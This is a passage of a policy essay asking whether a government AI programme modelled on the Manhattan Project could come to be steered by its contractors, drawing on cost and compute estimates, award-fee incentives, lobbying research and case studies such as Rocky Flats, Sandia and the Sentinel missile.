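Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), by a former nuclear war planner, says that "AI has no plutonium" but still calls for export controls on the most advanced chips and on the large clusters of them that companies use for training. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review agree that chips are the best substitute for plutonium, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

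Chips are an imperfect substitute for nuclear material, because they don't emit radiation that inspectors can detect. The larger difference is that a trained model is a file, so a thief who copies its weights (the numbers in that file) needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz notes that nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to this. Fuchs could not have carried a copy of a working bomb out of Los Alamos.

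Gibbons approaches the same problem through the Pentagon's idea of nuclear "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control at all times. The armed forces try never to let a nuclear weapon out of their custody, but AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. They can't hold every model back and stay in business, though they sometimes hold one back. Anthropic, for example, first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users who could repair the security flaws it found.

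A state project would not have to sell anything, so it could restrict access to its best models. This advantage is probably the best argument for a state project that comes out of the comparison, but it depends on the government protecting the model files better than it protected the plans for the plutonium bomb.

### Would it stay secret?

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most Americans, but Soviet spies obtained its designs. An AI project might be harder to hide, because its data centres and its recruitment of well-known researchers would reveal it. Rivals would be watching for both, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. By one estimate discussed below, the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, while New York City uses 5.7 on average. But the government might protect particular methods and weights better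 than it protected the bomb designs, especially if only a few hundred people had access to them.

Levin and Maas thought a project could attract less notice by spreading its computers across many sites or secretly supporting private companies. Companies are now building so many data centres that a government could perhaps hide some of its work among them. Hiding the spending from Congress for several years, as Groves did, would be much harder.

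The government would have to announce a state AI project and defend it in public, which Groves never had to do during the war. I don't think this weakens the case for such a project very much, and for anyone worried about contractors setting the priorities, it would be an improvement.

### The money

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the same share of GDP for 1944.

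*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts 0.4 per cent of GDP at about $122 billion in July 2025, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 5.6 per cent, on the first official estimate (*U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter*, The Ritz Herald, 2026). If it has grown at about that rate since July 2025, GDP is now roughly $32.5 trillion, and 0.4 per cent of it is about $130 billion.

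| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak, scaled to 2020 (Levin and Maas) | $80 billion | 0.4% |
| The same, scaled to mid-2025 (Berg and Ho) | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| The same, scaled to late 2026 | about $130 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak during the Apollo programme, scaled to mid-2025 (Berg and Ho) | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending planned by four technology companies for 2026 | about $725 billion | about 2.2% |

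The last row covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, using figures Tom's Hardware published in 2026 after the companies' first-quarter results. The four companies plan to spend five to six times as much this year as a scaled-up Manhattan Project would. At that rate, they spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the original project every two to four weeks.

The comparison makes the companies' effort look somewhat larger than it is. Capital spending includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, some of it abroad, and the four companies are competing with each other. Much of the AI hardware serves customers instead of training new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But even a fifth of $725 billion is $145 billion, still more than the scaled-up Manhattan Project.

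Levin and Maas wrongly expected a sprint to AGI to be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (IIIa, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster"), expected the industry's own revenue to draw in trillions of dollars. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also projected that companies could pay for very large increases in computing power without government help.

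Spending $130 billion a year would be a heavier burden on the government than the same share of GDP was in 1944. The two wartime percentages imply that Washington was then spending about 40 per cent of GDP. It now spends less than a quarter, so the project would take more than 1.6 per cent of the federal budget.

### How much computing power could it get?

Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used two methods to estimate what a national project could build by the end of 2027. They measured the result in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model.

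The first estimate assumed a government budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent spent on hardware, and chips that gave 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. A 100-day training run would then reach about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The budget was based on NASA's peak share of GDP. Using the Manhattan Project's share instead would halve the result, to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

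The second estimate was based on projected Nvidia sales to American companies. If the government combined nearly all of that hardware, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the time, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

Their headline figure is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. They thought electricity would be a smaller obstacle than chips, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027 and the project would need 7.4. Pooling the chips alone would speed things up by about a year.

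This was a careful estimate of what was physically possible, and Berg and Ho did not predict that a project would happen. Events have overtaken it in several ways:

- **Spending.** They expected American companies to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware. The four companies' plans for 2026 are about three times that, though their figure includes buildings and much else.
- **Time.** The government did not start in 2025. A project that began now would have one year left instead of two and a half, so it could hardly reach the target by buying new chips. It would have to take over chips that companies already own or have ordered.
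- **Demand.** Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A government that gathered up the chips would be taking them from paying customers.

Berg and Ho also warned that a very large training run needs many smaller trial runs first, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them.

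Groves also had more trouble getting materials than money. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists among the limits on AI electric power, advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into a finished chip) and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The government has some powers that companies lack. It could speed up permits for power stations, or put its own orders first by using the DX rating that the US-China Commission proposed. These powers are a better argument for a state project than the size of the federal budget. But a priority rating wouldn't increase the supply of chips in the short run, so the project would move ahead partly by slowing down the labs whose researchers it needed.

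## How could a contractor come to set a programme's priorities?

A contractor could come to set the priorities of an AI programme without breaking a rule or disobeying an order. People who worry about this usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. The government doesn't know enough about advanced AI to direct the work itself.
2. It therefore hires companies that do.
3. It pays those companies for some results, such as finishing on time, and pays little or nothing for others.
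4. The companies put their effort into what pays, and the programme's real aims drift the same way.

The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that officials either don't notice the drift or can't correct it. Much of the research on defence procurement bears on this assumption.

### Eisenhower's warning

President Eisenhower gave the best-known version of this worry in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had no armaments industry before the Second World War, because ordinary manufacturers could switch to weapons when needed. By 1961, he said, it had a permanent one and spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower thought this industry was necessary, but he warned that the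 armed forces and their suppliers could together gain unwarranted influence, "sought or unsought", which means it could arise without a plot. The warning applies equally to General Arnold, who wanted the B-29 partly to win the air force its independence.

In a less famous passage that is arguably more relevant to AI, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He treated this as a separate danger from the arms industry. A frontier lab that built superintelligence for the Pentagon would belong to both the arms industry and that elite.

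Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, applied Eisenhower's warning to the AI labs. He criticised a memorandum in which the Biden administration told agencies to adopt AI for national security and buy it faster. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, so he expected faster buying to entrench them, and he wanted the government to encourage more competitors. He makes a good case that a few firms would dominate the market, but that would not necessarily let them decide what the government uses AI for.

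### How far the argument holds

The Pentagon has less expertise in AI than the companies it buys from. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, its officials had realised by the mid-2010s that the department no longer drove innovation in technologies such as AI. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a missile, but one of its former procurement specialists said that in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer".

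However, directing work takes less knowledge than doing it. Groves could not have designed a reactor, but he had Bush, Conant and the university physicists to tell him whether DuPont's plans made sense. A government needs enough people who can recognise a bad answer and who don't work for the company that gave it. Recognising a bad answer would be harder in AI alignment than in reactor design, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

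The Pentagon routinely hires companies. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) puts its contracts at roughly half of the national defence budget, or more than $300 billion a year. But the government can hire a contractor and still direct the work itself, as it did at Los Alamos.

The contract determines whether a company gets paid for the wrong results. DuPont's fee was one dollar whatever happened at Hanford. An award fee depends on how the government scores the contractor's performance, so it can give a company a reason to prefer one goal over another.

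### An invented example

In an invented example, a company building an advanced AI system for the Pentagon can earn an award fee of up to $100 million. Officials score the company from 0 to 1 on schedule, safety and cost, and pay it a share of the fee equal to the weighted average of those scores. The company's engineers want to pause for three months to test the system's alignment.

| Goal | Weight | Score without the pause | Score with the pause | Change in the fee |
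|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | −$24 million |
| Safety | 20% | 0.7 | 0.95 | +$5 million |
| Cost | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Total fee | | $84 million | $65 million | −$19 million |

The pause lowers the schedule score by 0.4, which costs the company $24 million (0.4 × $60 million). It raises the safety score by 0.25, which earns the company $5 million (0.25 × $20 million). The company therefore loses $19 million by testing its system properly. The loss would normally be larger, because a three-month delay would add to costs and this example leaves the cost score unchanged.

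For the pause to pay for itself, the gain on safety has to match the loss on schedule:

0.25 × safety weight = 0.4 × schedule weight

So safety would need 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 times the weight of schedule. If cost kept its 20 per cent, safety would need about 49 per cent and schedule about 31 per cent. In the example, safety has a third of schedule's weight. Even a perfect safety score would add just $6 million, which the company would lose if its schedule score fell by a tenth of a point.

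Real award fees have been much less precise than this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied a sample of 93 Pentagon award-fee and incentive-fee contracts active between 1999 and 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) estimates that the typical award-fee contract paid 90 per cent of the available fee, and that the Pentagon paid about $8 billion in total, regardless of how the programmes turned out. About half of the contractors who missed some of the fee got a second chance to earn it. Officials often scored things like how well managers responded to feedback and whether paperwork arrived on time, rather than whether the weapon worked.

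This evidence weakens the simple version of the argument, because a company that expects about 90 per cent of the fee whatever it does has little reason to rush a system to raise its schedule score. GAO also cites decades of research that found incentive fees had no consistent effect on how well contractors controlled costs. But for the same reason, giving safety a large weight might not improve safety much either. A contractor probably cares more about keeping the programme going and winning the next contract than about a few points of fee, and both depend on satisfying the officials in charge.

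The government also chose to put 60 per cent of the weight on schedule. A contractor that responds to those weights is following the government's priorities, even if officials chose them badly. To set the priorities itself, the contractor would have to influence the requirements, the scores or the government's alternatives.

### Writing the requirements

A requirement is the buyer's written statement of what a system must do. If a company persuades officials to require a working system by June and to leave out a test for deception, it won't have to argue against the test later.

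For years the Pentagon wrote detailed requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes another approach that the Pentagon now uses more often, in which officials describe a problem and companies pitch solutions with short papers, slides and videos. Officials judge each pitch on its merits instead of against fixed criteria. They can then sign an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most standard contracting rules, and if the prototype works, the company can move into production without competing again. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion.

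Buying this way gives companies more say over what the government ends up wanting, though there are good reasons for it. The old process was slow, and officials who try to specify a technology they don't understand may well specify the wrong thing. The growth in these agreements means companies have more chances to shape a programme, but it doesn't show how often they use those chances to serve themselves.

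Companies and investors can also influence policy before anyone writes a requirement. While chairing a Pentagon advisory board in 2019, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, recommended wider use of other transactions. He also chaired a national commission on AI that pushed for more military spending on it, and critics objected that he was investing in AI start-ups at the same time. Both recommendations may have been right, but officials who lack expertise need advice from people like Schmidt, many of whom have money in the industry.

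### Knowing more than the buyer

Once work starts, the contractor knows more about it than anyone in the government does. Economists have studied how buyers cope with this, mostly in private industry. In research that Carril and Duggan cite, buyers tended to prefer cost-plus contracts when quality was hard to observe and costs were hard to predict, and they awarded complex projects with less competition. An advanced AI project would have all three features, so a government would probably compare few companies before choosing one, then repay its costs.

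The company would also supply much of the evidence for its own scores. In the invented example, its managers might find a set of tests that the system passes easily, and use the results to raise the safety score from 0.7 to 0.95 without pausing. They would gain the $5 million and keep the $24 million. They needn't be dishonest to do this, since people who want to finish on time can convince themselves that the tests they have already run are good enough.

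Overworked officials make the problem worse. Carril and Duggan also cite a study of federal procurement which argues that heavier workloads lead contracting officers to award more cost-plus contracts and more contracts without competition. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department could not say how many other transaction agreements it had signed or what they were worth. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that a poorly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to account.

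### Lobbying

Military spending rose suddenly after the attacks of September 2001, for reasons that no company had planned. This gave researchers an unusually good chance to study political influence. Ağca and Igan compared what happened to defence firms with and without political connections.

| Type of connection | Rise in contracts for firms with it | Rise for firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% |
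| Campaign contributions | 40% | 12% |
| Board members with ties to the Pentagon | 55% | 14% |

Ağca and Igan found that smaller firms and firms with weaker operating results also won larger contracts if they lobbied. This suggests that the difference does not simply reflect large firms lobbying more and being able to expand faster in a war. Ağca and Igan conclude that merit alone did not decide who got the money.

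These studies measured who won contracts, but not what the contracts were for. A company could use lobbying to take work from a rival without changing the government's aims. Still, a government that chooses a contractor partly for political reasons may get a less capable one, and the same lobbyists can argue for a bigger budget or an earlier deadline.

AI companies are new to defence lobbying and still spend much less on it than traditional arms firms. Nine of them tied to recent Pentagon AI awards raised their spending on it from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

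### Jobs in many districts

A prime contractor can spread subcontracts for parts and services across many congressional districts. Members of Congress from those districts may then defend the programme even when the Pentagon wants to cut it, because their constituents' jobs depend on it. Eisenhower said that the influence of the military and the arms industry was "felt in every city, every state house, every office of the Federal government".

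It is hard to show that a company spread its work around for this purpose, because the programme may simply have needed more factories, as the B-29 programme did.

An AI programme might have only a few hundred researchers, probably in one or two places. Its political support would come from data centres, power stations and chip factories, which can employ people almost anywhere. The companies building these would want a large, long-lasting programme, but most would have no particular reason to care whether the researchers stopped for three months to run tests. Their support is therefore more likely to make the programme hard to cancel than to change how it treats safety.

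### The revolving door

Many former Pentagon officials go to work for its suppliers, a practice critics call the revolving door. GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 recent former senior or acquisition officials in 2019. That is fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 100,000 who had left such jobs since 2014, but some of those who joined contractors had been very senior. In *Brass Parachutes*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, tracked at least 380 high-ranking officials and officers who had moved to defence contractors, including 25 generals of the top rank. Nearly 90 per cent of the hires it counted became registered lobbyists.

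Companies seem to hire officials for their knowledge rather than to reward them for past favours. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, studied the careers of more than 420,000 people in top positions at nearly 13,000 firms. If the jobs were rewards for favours, as is usually suspected, a company's contracts should increase before it hires the official. The increase instead came after the hire, as expected if companies wanted the official's knowledge, and firms were then almost twice as likely to win contracts. Emery and Faccio found no systematic evidence of favours exchanged for jobs, even among presidential appointees, although there have been individual criminal cases.

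Contracts that a firm won after hiring a former official were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. One explanation is that former officials know how to bid low and ask for more later. Project difficulty doesn't explain the result, because the effect was concentrated in simpler contracts. Emery and Faccio put the cost to the government at nearly $30 billion across the whole executive branch between 2000 and 2018.

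Ağca and Igan lean more towards the exchange of favours, so the research doesn't settle how common outright corruption is. For an AI programme, this may not matter much. A former official can use legitimate knowledge of how the Pentagon works to help a company get its preferred deadline into a contract, and officials who hope for a job in the industry may be reluctant to make enemies there.

People also move from industry into government. *Closing the Reverse Revolving Door* (Davis, 2024) proposes restrictions on contractors' employees who seek government posts. The under secretary of the Army, Michael Obadal, came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, co-founded a private equity firm that invests in Pentagon contractors. If a government lacks expertise, hiring people from industry is one of the few quick ways to get it. The officials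 best able to question a company are therefore likely to include some who used to work for it, or hope to. Eliet-Doillet, who studies officials who join venture capital firms, notes that an ethics pledge with stricter rules for appointees, including limits on their later jobs, ended on 20 January 2025.

### From 51 firms to five

In the autumn of 1993, William Perry, the deputy secretary of defense, told about two dozen executives at a Pentagon dinner to prepare for deep cuts now that the Cold War was over. People in the industry later called the dinner the Last Supper. "We expect defense companies to go out of business," Perry said afterwards, according to POGO's *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry*.

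The companies responded by merging. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed joined Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon took over Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defence business. The Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, stopped Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman in 1998. The number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Over about three decades, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers from eight to three, according to a Pentagon report quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of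 competition in the defense industry?* (2022).

These counts cover only firms that can build major weapons, and thousands of smaller companies also sell directly to the Pentagon. Mergers were only one reason the industry shrank. The *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* reports a loss of 19,292 prime contractors of all sizes between 2015 and 2022, far more than mergers could explain. Some markets may also have room for only a few suppliers. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* points out that a new submarine yard costs billions of dollars.

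When few suppliers are left, a government can become dependent on one of them. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that a prime contractor without rivals can dictate "terms, timelines, and costs". The dependence is worse if the contractor owns the designs and data, because the government may then have to buy every upgrade from it. The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) acknowledges that suppliers have used such ownership rights to limit competition. An AI contract could create the same problem by leaving the model's weights and training methods with the company. If officials then decided halfway through that safety should count for 49 per cent of the fee instead of 20, the company could refuse or set its own price for agreeing, because they would have no other supplier.

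In the best study of the 1990s mergers, Carril and Duggan compared types of product in which the merging firms had sold a lot with types in which they had sold little. They estimate that a merger between two firms that each had 10 per cent of a market would raise the share of money spent without real competition by 7 percentage points, and the share spent through cost-plus contracts by 5 points. But they found no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of what the Pentagon bought. They argue that the firms had reason not to exploit the government, because it was often the only customer and would be buying again.

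Their data end in 2001 and measure costs rather than who set the goals. Their explanation also depends on the firm needing the Pentagon's business, as Lockheed Martin does. A frontier lab with hundreds of millions of other users could walk away.

### What could hold a contractor back?

The government sets the contract's weights and can change them. It could also withhold the schedule fee until the system passes a safety test. If the invented contract required a safety score of 0.9 before paying for schedule, the company would earn $30 million without the pause and $65 million with it. Officials would then not need to find exactly the right weights, but they would need a test that the company couldn't influence.

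GAO's *Defense Contracting* describes a Pentagon shift since 2010 from award fees, which depend on officials' judgement, to incentive fees, which are calculated by formula against targets set in advance. A formula makes it harder for a contractor to argue for a higher fee than it has earned. But formulas suit cost and delivery dates much better than alignment, and a reform meant to strengthen the government's control could leave safety out of the fee because nobody knows how to measure it.

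Officials may also want to hurry. If Congress and the president believe they are in a race with China, they will prioritise speed even if no contractor lobbies them to. The programme would then neglect safety because of its political leaders, and changing the contractor wouldn't help.

Concern for its reputation gives a company some reason to be careful, because it may not get another contract if it delivers a dangerous system. This incentive is strongest when failures show up quickly and someone can trace them to the company. A hidden flaw in an AI model might appear only years later, after the managers and officials responsible had moved on. Liability could also help, but a company asked to build superintelligence would probably want the same protection from lawsuits that DuPont got at Hanford.

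Frontier labs are also under pressure to hurry when they have no government contract. A lab that delays a model for three months may lose customers to a rival and have to explain the delay to investors, so leaving the work to the market instead of contractors would not remove the pressure. A cost-plus government contract could even reduce it, because the Pentagon would keep paying the engineers' salaries during a pause, which a lab's ordinary customers have no reason to do.

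## What does the record of contractor-run programmes show?

Contractors have run American weapons and research programmes both well and badly. In the five cases below, the worst results came where the government cared more about output than about the law, or had not worked out what it was buying. The best came under a Navy office with enough in-house expertise to judge its contractors' work. One contractor allegedly spent public money trying to keep its contract, but it did not change what the programme made.

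This section includes these five cases because courts, auditors and historians have written about them at length. Two became well known only because investigators suspected the contractor of wrongdoing. The five therefore cannot show how often contractor-run programmes fail.

| Programme and contractor | Who wrote the requirements | Who held the technical judgement | How the firm earned its money | Who could stop the work |
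|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (Martin Marietta, Lockheed) | DARPA | DARPA's managers, university researchers and the firms' engineers | Research contracts | DARPA |
| Rocky Flats (Rockwell) | The Energy Department | Mostly Rockwell, under the department's supervision | Repaid costs, plus bonuses | The department, though in the end the FBI stepped in |
| Sandia (Lockheed Martin) | The Energy Department | The laboratory's staff, who worked for a Lockheed Martin subsidiary | A management fee | The department, which could also change the operator |
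| Sentinel missile (Northrop Grumman) | The Air Force | The company and an Air Force office | Repaid costs, plus a fee tied to targets | The Pentagon and Congress |
| Polaris missile (Lockheed) | A special Navy office | The same office, with help from its contractors and outside laboratories | Repaid costs, plus a fee | The Navy, the president and Congress |

### Strategic Computing and its demonstrations

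Strategic Computing, a ten-year DARPA programme that began in October 1983, is the closest precedent for a military programme to build AGI. Its planners wanted machines that could see, reason and understand speech, but they misjudged how close AGI was.

They tied this research to a few military applications. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the applications were meant to focus the research and show its value to DARPA's military customers. Two of the applications went to companies that later merged to form Lockheed Martin. Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large driverless vehicle that steered using cameras and other sensors. Lockheed led one of two teams on the Pilot's Associate, a set of programs that would advise a fighter pilot in flight.

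DARPA officials disagreed about whether to promise applications. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing research, saw little point in this because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, also knew the research was uncertain, but he thought the agency had to promise applications to get a bigger computing budget. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, credits Cooper with selling the programme to Washington.

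Once DARPA had promised a vehicle, Martin Marietta had to show one working. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration*, by its engineers Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), describes an early attempt to make the vehicle follow a road. According to Roland and Shiman's history, the demonstrations came to shape the research. An engineer who must get a vehicle down a particular road by a set date will do best with a method that works on that road, but a university researcher who wants computers to see in general needs time on the same vehicle to try methods that will often fail.

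People in the field knew about this problem. In a paper on robotic land vehicles, Leighty and Lane describe a partnership meant to ease it. DARPA would develop navigation technology, and the Army's tank command would combine it with other technology in demonstrations for potential users.

The National Academies credit the Land Vehicle with the next major advance in getting robots to move outdoors by themselves. At a 25th anniversary event, people who had worked on it remembered a slow machine with electronics packed in dry ice, but they still considered it a success, according to FlightGlobal. Lockheed Martin hosted the event, so a favourable account was to be expected. DARPA's larger goal of machine intelligence stayed far out of reach, and building a vehicle that could follow a road did little to show the agency how far away that goal was.

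Cooper, not Martin Marietta, had asked for applications to be the selling point, because he needed money from Congress. A government AGI programme would be under the same pressure at every budget. Its managers could easily stage an impressive demonstration of what their model can do, but would find it much harder to show that it is safe.

### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats was a government-owned plant near Denver that made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International, an aerospace company, ran it for the Energy Department. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

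Rockwell responded by suing the government that September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. on A-Plant Waste Disposal* (1989), the company wanted a court to guarantee that it would not face criminal charges for its continuing operations. It complained that its contract required it to dispose of toxic waste in ways that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department considered illegal.

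In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under the hazardous waste laws and the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. A judge accepted the deal in June, calling it "just and fair and in the public interest", as the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell's $18.5-Million Fine Stands* (1992) reports. Rockwell still blamed its customer, the Energy Department, telling the court that the department had restricted its funds for environmental protection and had advised it that crucial environmental laws did not apply to the plant (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

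Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which investigated the plant, accused the department and Rockwell of conspiring to break environmental laws, and described the plant as the scene of "an on-going criminal enterprise". Its account matters because Rockwell, which was pleading guilty, had an obvious reason to spread the blame. But the jurors had mainly heard the prosecution's evidence, and no court ever tested their accusations.

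Some jurors had wanted larger fines and charges against individual Rockwell officials. A House subcommittee later criticised the Justice Department for its "extreme conservatism and lack of aggressiveness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report* (1993). The department replied that it had not handled the case perfectly but denied any institutional breakdown. Because Rockwell pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and it is still unclear how much of the fault was the company's and how much the department's.

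There is less evidence about Rockwell's incentives. *Trouble at Plutoniumville*, an article in the Denver weekly Westword, reports a complaint by environmentalists that Rockwell's fine for crimes at the plant was smaller than the bonuses it had received for running it. If that is right, it suggests that the officials who scored Rockwell's performance either did not know about the violations or deducted little for them. It is unclear from the complaint how much of the bonus money was for production.

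The Energy Department needed the triggers, paid the company that made them and was the plant's main supervisor. Only agencies that had no use for triggers intervened, and the plant stopped making them for good in 1989. An office that needed an AI model by a deadline and also certified its safety would have the same conflict of interest, whether or not it hired a contractor.

### Lobbying to keep Sandia

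Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. It is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. Sandia Corporation, which became a wholly owned subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, operated it for more than twenty years. The contract dated from 1993 and was due to expire in September 2012.

In a November 2014 report, the Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, found that Lockheed Martin had used federal funds to seek an extension of its contract without competition. He accepted that, as a for-profit company, it had "a corporate interest in the future" of the contract, but concluded that the contract and federal law prohibited it from using public money this way. The Center for Public Integrity, which obtained the report, notes that the existing contract paid for the analysis and strategy as well as the lobbying. One consultant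 suggested telling decision-makers that competition was not in the government's interest, according to KSL's *Lab manager settles lobbying claims with $4.8M payment*.

In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the allegations. The Justice Department's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) cites the Byrd Amendment, which bars companies from using federal money to lobby for federal contracts, and the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government payment. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The company said it had believed its spending was allowable but admitted that it had "acted too early and too independently".

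The payment came out of the $26 million fee that Lockheed Martin earned for managing the laboratory, according to Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress*, and was a little under a fifth of that fee. Greg Mello, who runs a watchdog group in New Mexico, called it a token fine. It was small compared with the value of running the laboratory for several more years.

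Federal News Network reports that the department extended the company's contract by 18 months, into March 2014, and then by another two years without competition. It isn't known whether the lobbying made any difference, because agencies often extend such contracts when they aren't ready to hold a competition.

This is the clearest of the five cases of a contractor pursuing its own interests at public expense. It shows no sign that Lockheed Martin tried to change what kind of weapons Sandia worked on, but a company that can avoid competition is harder to discipline over anything else, including its priorities. The government eventually opened the contract to other bidders, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017 with the same buildings and equipment and most of the same staff.

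### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile will replace the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the Air Force has kept in underground silos for more than 50 years. The Air Force also has to replace more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities across five states. Northrop Grumman won the development contract in 2020 as the only bidder, after Boeing dropped out.

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme had exceeded the cost limits in the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The Act requires a weapons programme whose unit cost grows very sharply to end unless the Pentagon certifies that it should continue. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the increase at 81 per cent. The Air Force now estimates a total cost of at least $141 billion, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), which implies an earlier estimate of roughly $78 billion. The Pentagon certified the programme in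 July 2024 but withdrew its Milestone B approval, the permission to begin full development.

GAO lists several weaknesses behind the cost increase. The programme had no integrated master schedule, its software tools and processes were immature, and the design of the launch facility was unfinished. The Air Force caused some of these problems itself. It approved full development in 2020 without settling how big the launch control complexes should be. According to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*, General Dale White, who now oversees the programme, said that one of the first steps in fixing it was to bring together the senior officers responsible for the requirements for "a hard conversation", which started with the size of those complexes.

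Air Force officials worried that Northrop Grumman could not finish the software on time. According to GAO, about 18 per cent of the code existed in early 2026, and the amount had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on the software's requirements. Several missile components also had problems in ground tests.

The company has a cost-plus-incentive contract, so its fee depends on a formula rather than a score from officials. But the formula needs a sensible target, which is hard to set for a silo that nobody has designed.

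Officials have recently been more optimistic. In September 2026 the Air Force announced that it had stacked a complete inert missile on a test pad in California, and White said the programme was on track to regain its Milestone B approval, which the Air Force planned for the end of the year. Asked about cost, he said "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now", according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* reports that Northrop Grumman said on 2 December that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027.

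The first flight, now set for 2027, will be a less demanding test than the one previously planned. The programme had intended to make its first flight from a silo in March 2028. It now plans to fly the first five missiles from a pad above ground, with fewer requirements, and has delayed the first silo launch by about two years, to the spring or early summer of 2030. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) explains that the pad flights will let engineers learn about the missile sooner, which is a good reason for the change.

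Because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. That prospect helps explain why the Pentagon did not cancel Sentinel when the law gave it the chance. Officials considered Sentinel essential and had no other supplier ready. If they thought they were in a race for superintelligence, they would probably be at least as reluctant to stop an AI programme that had gone badly over budget.

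### Polaris

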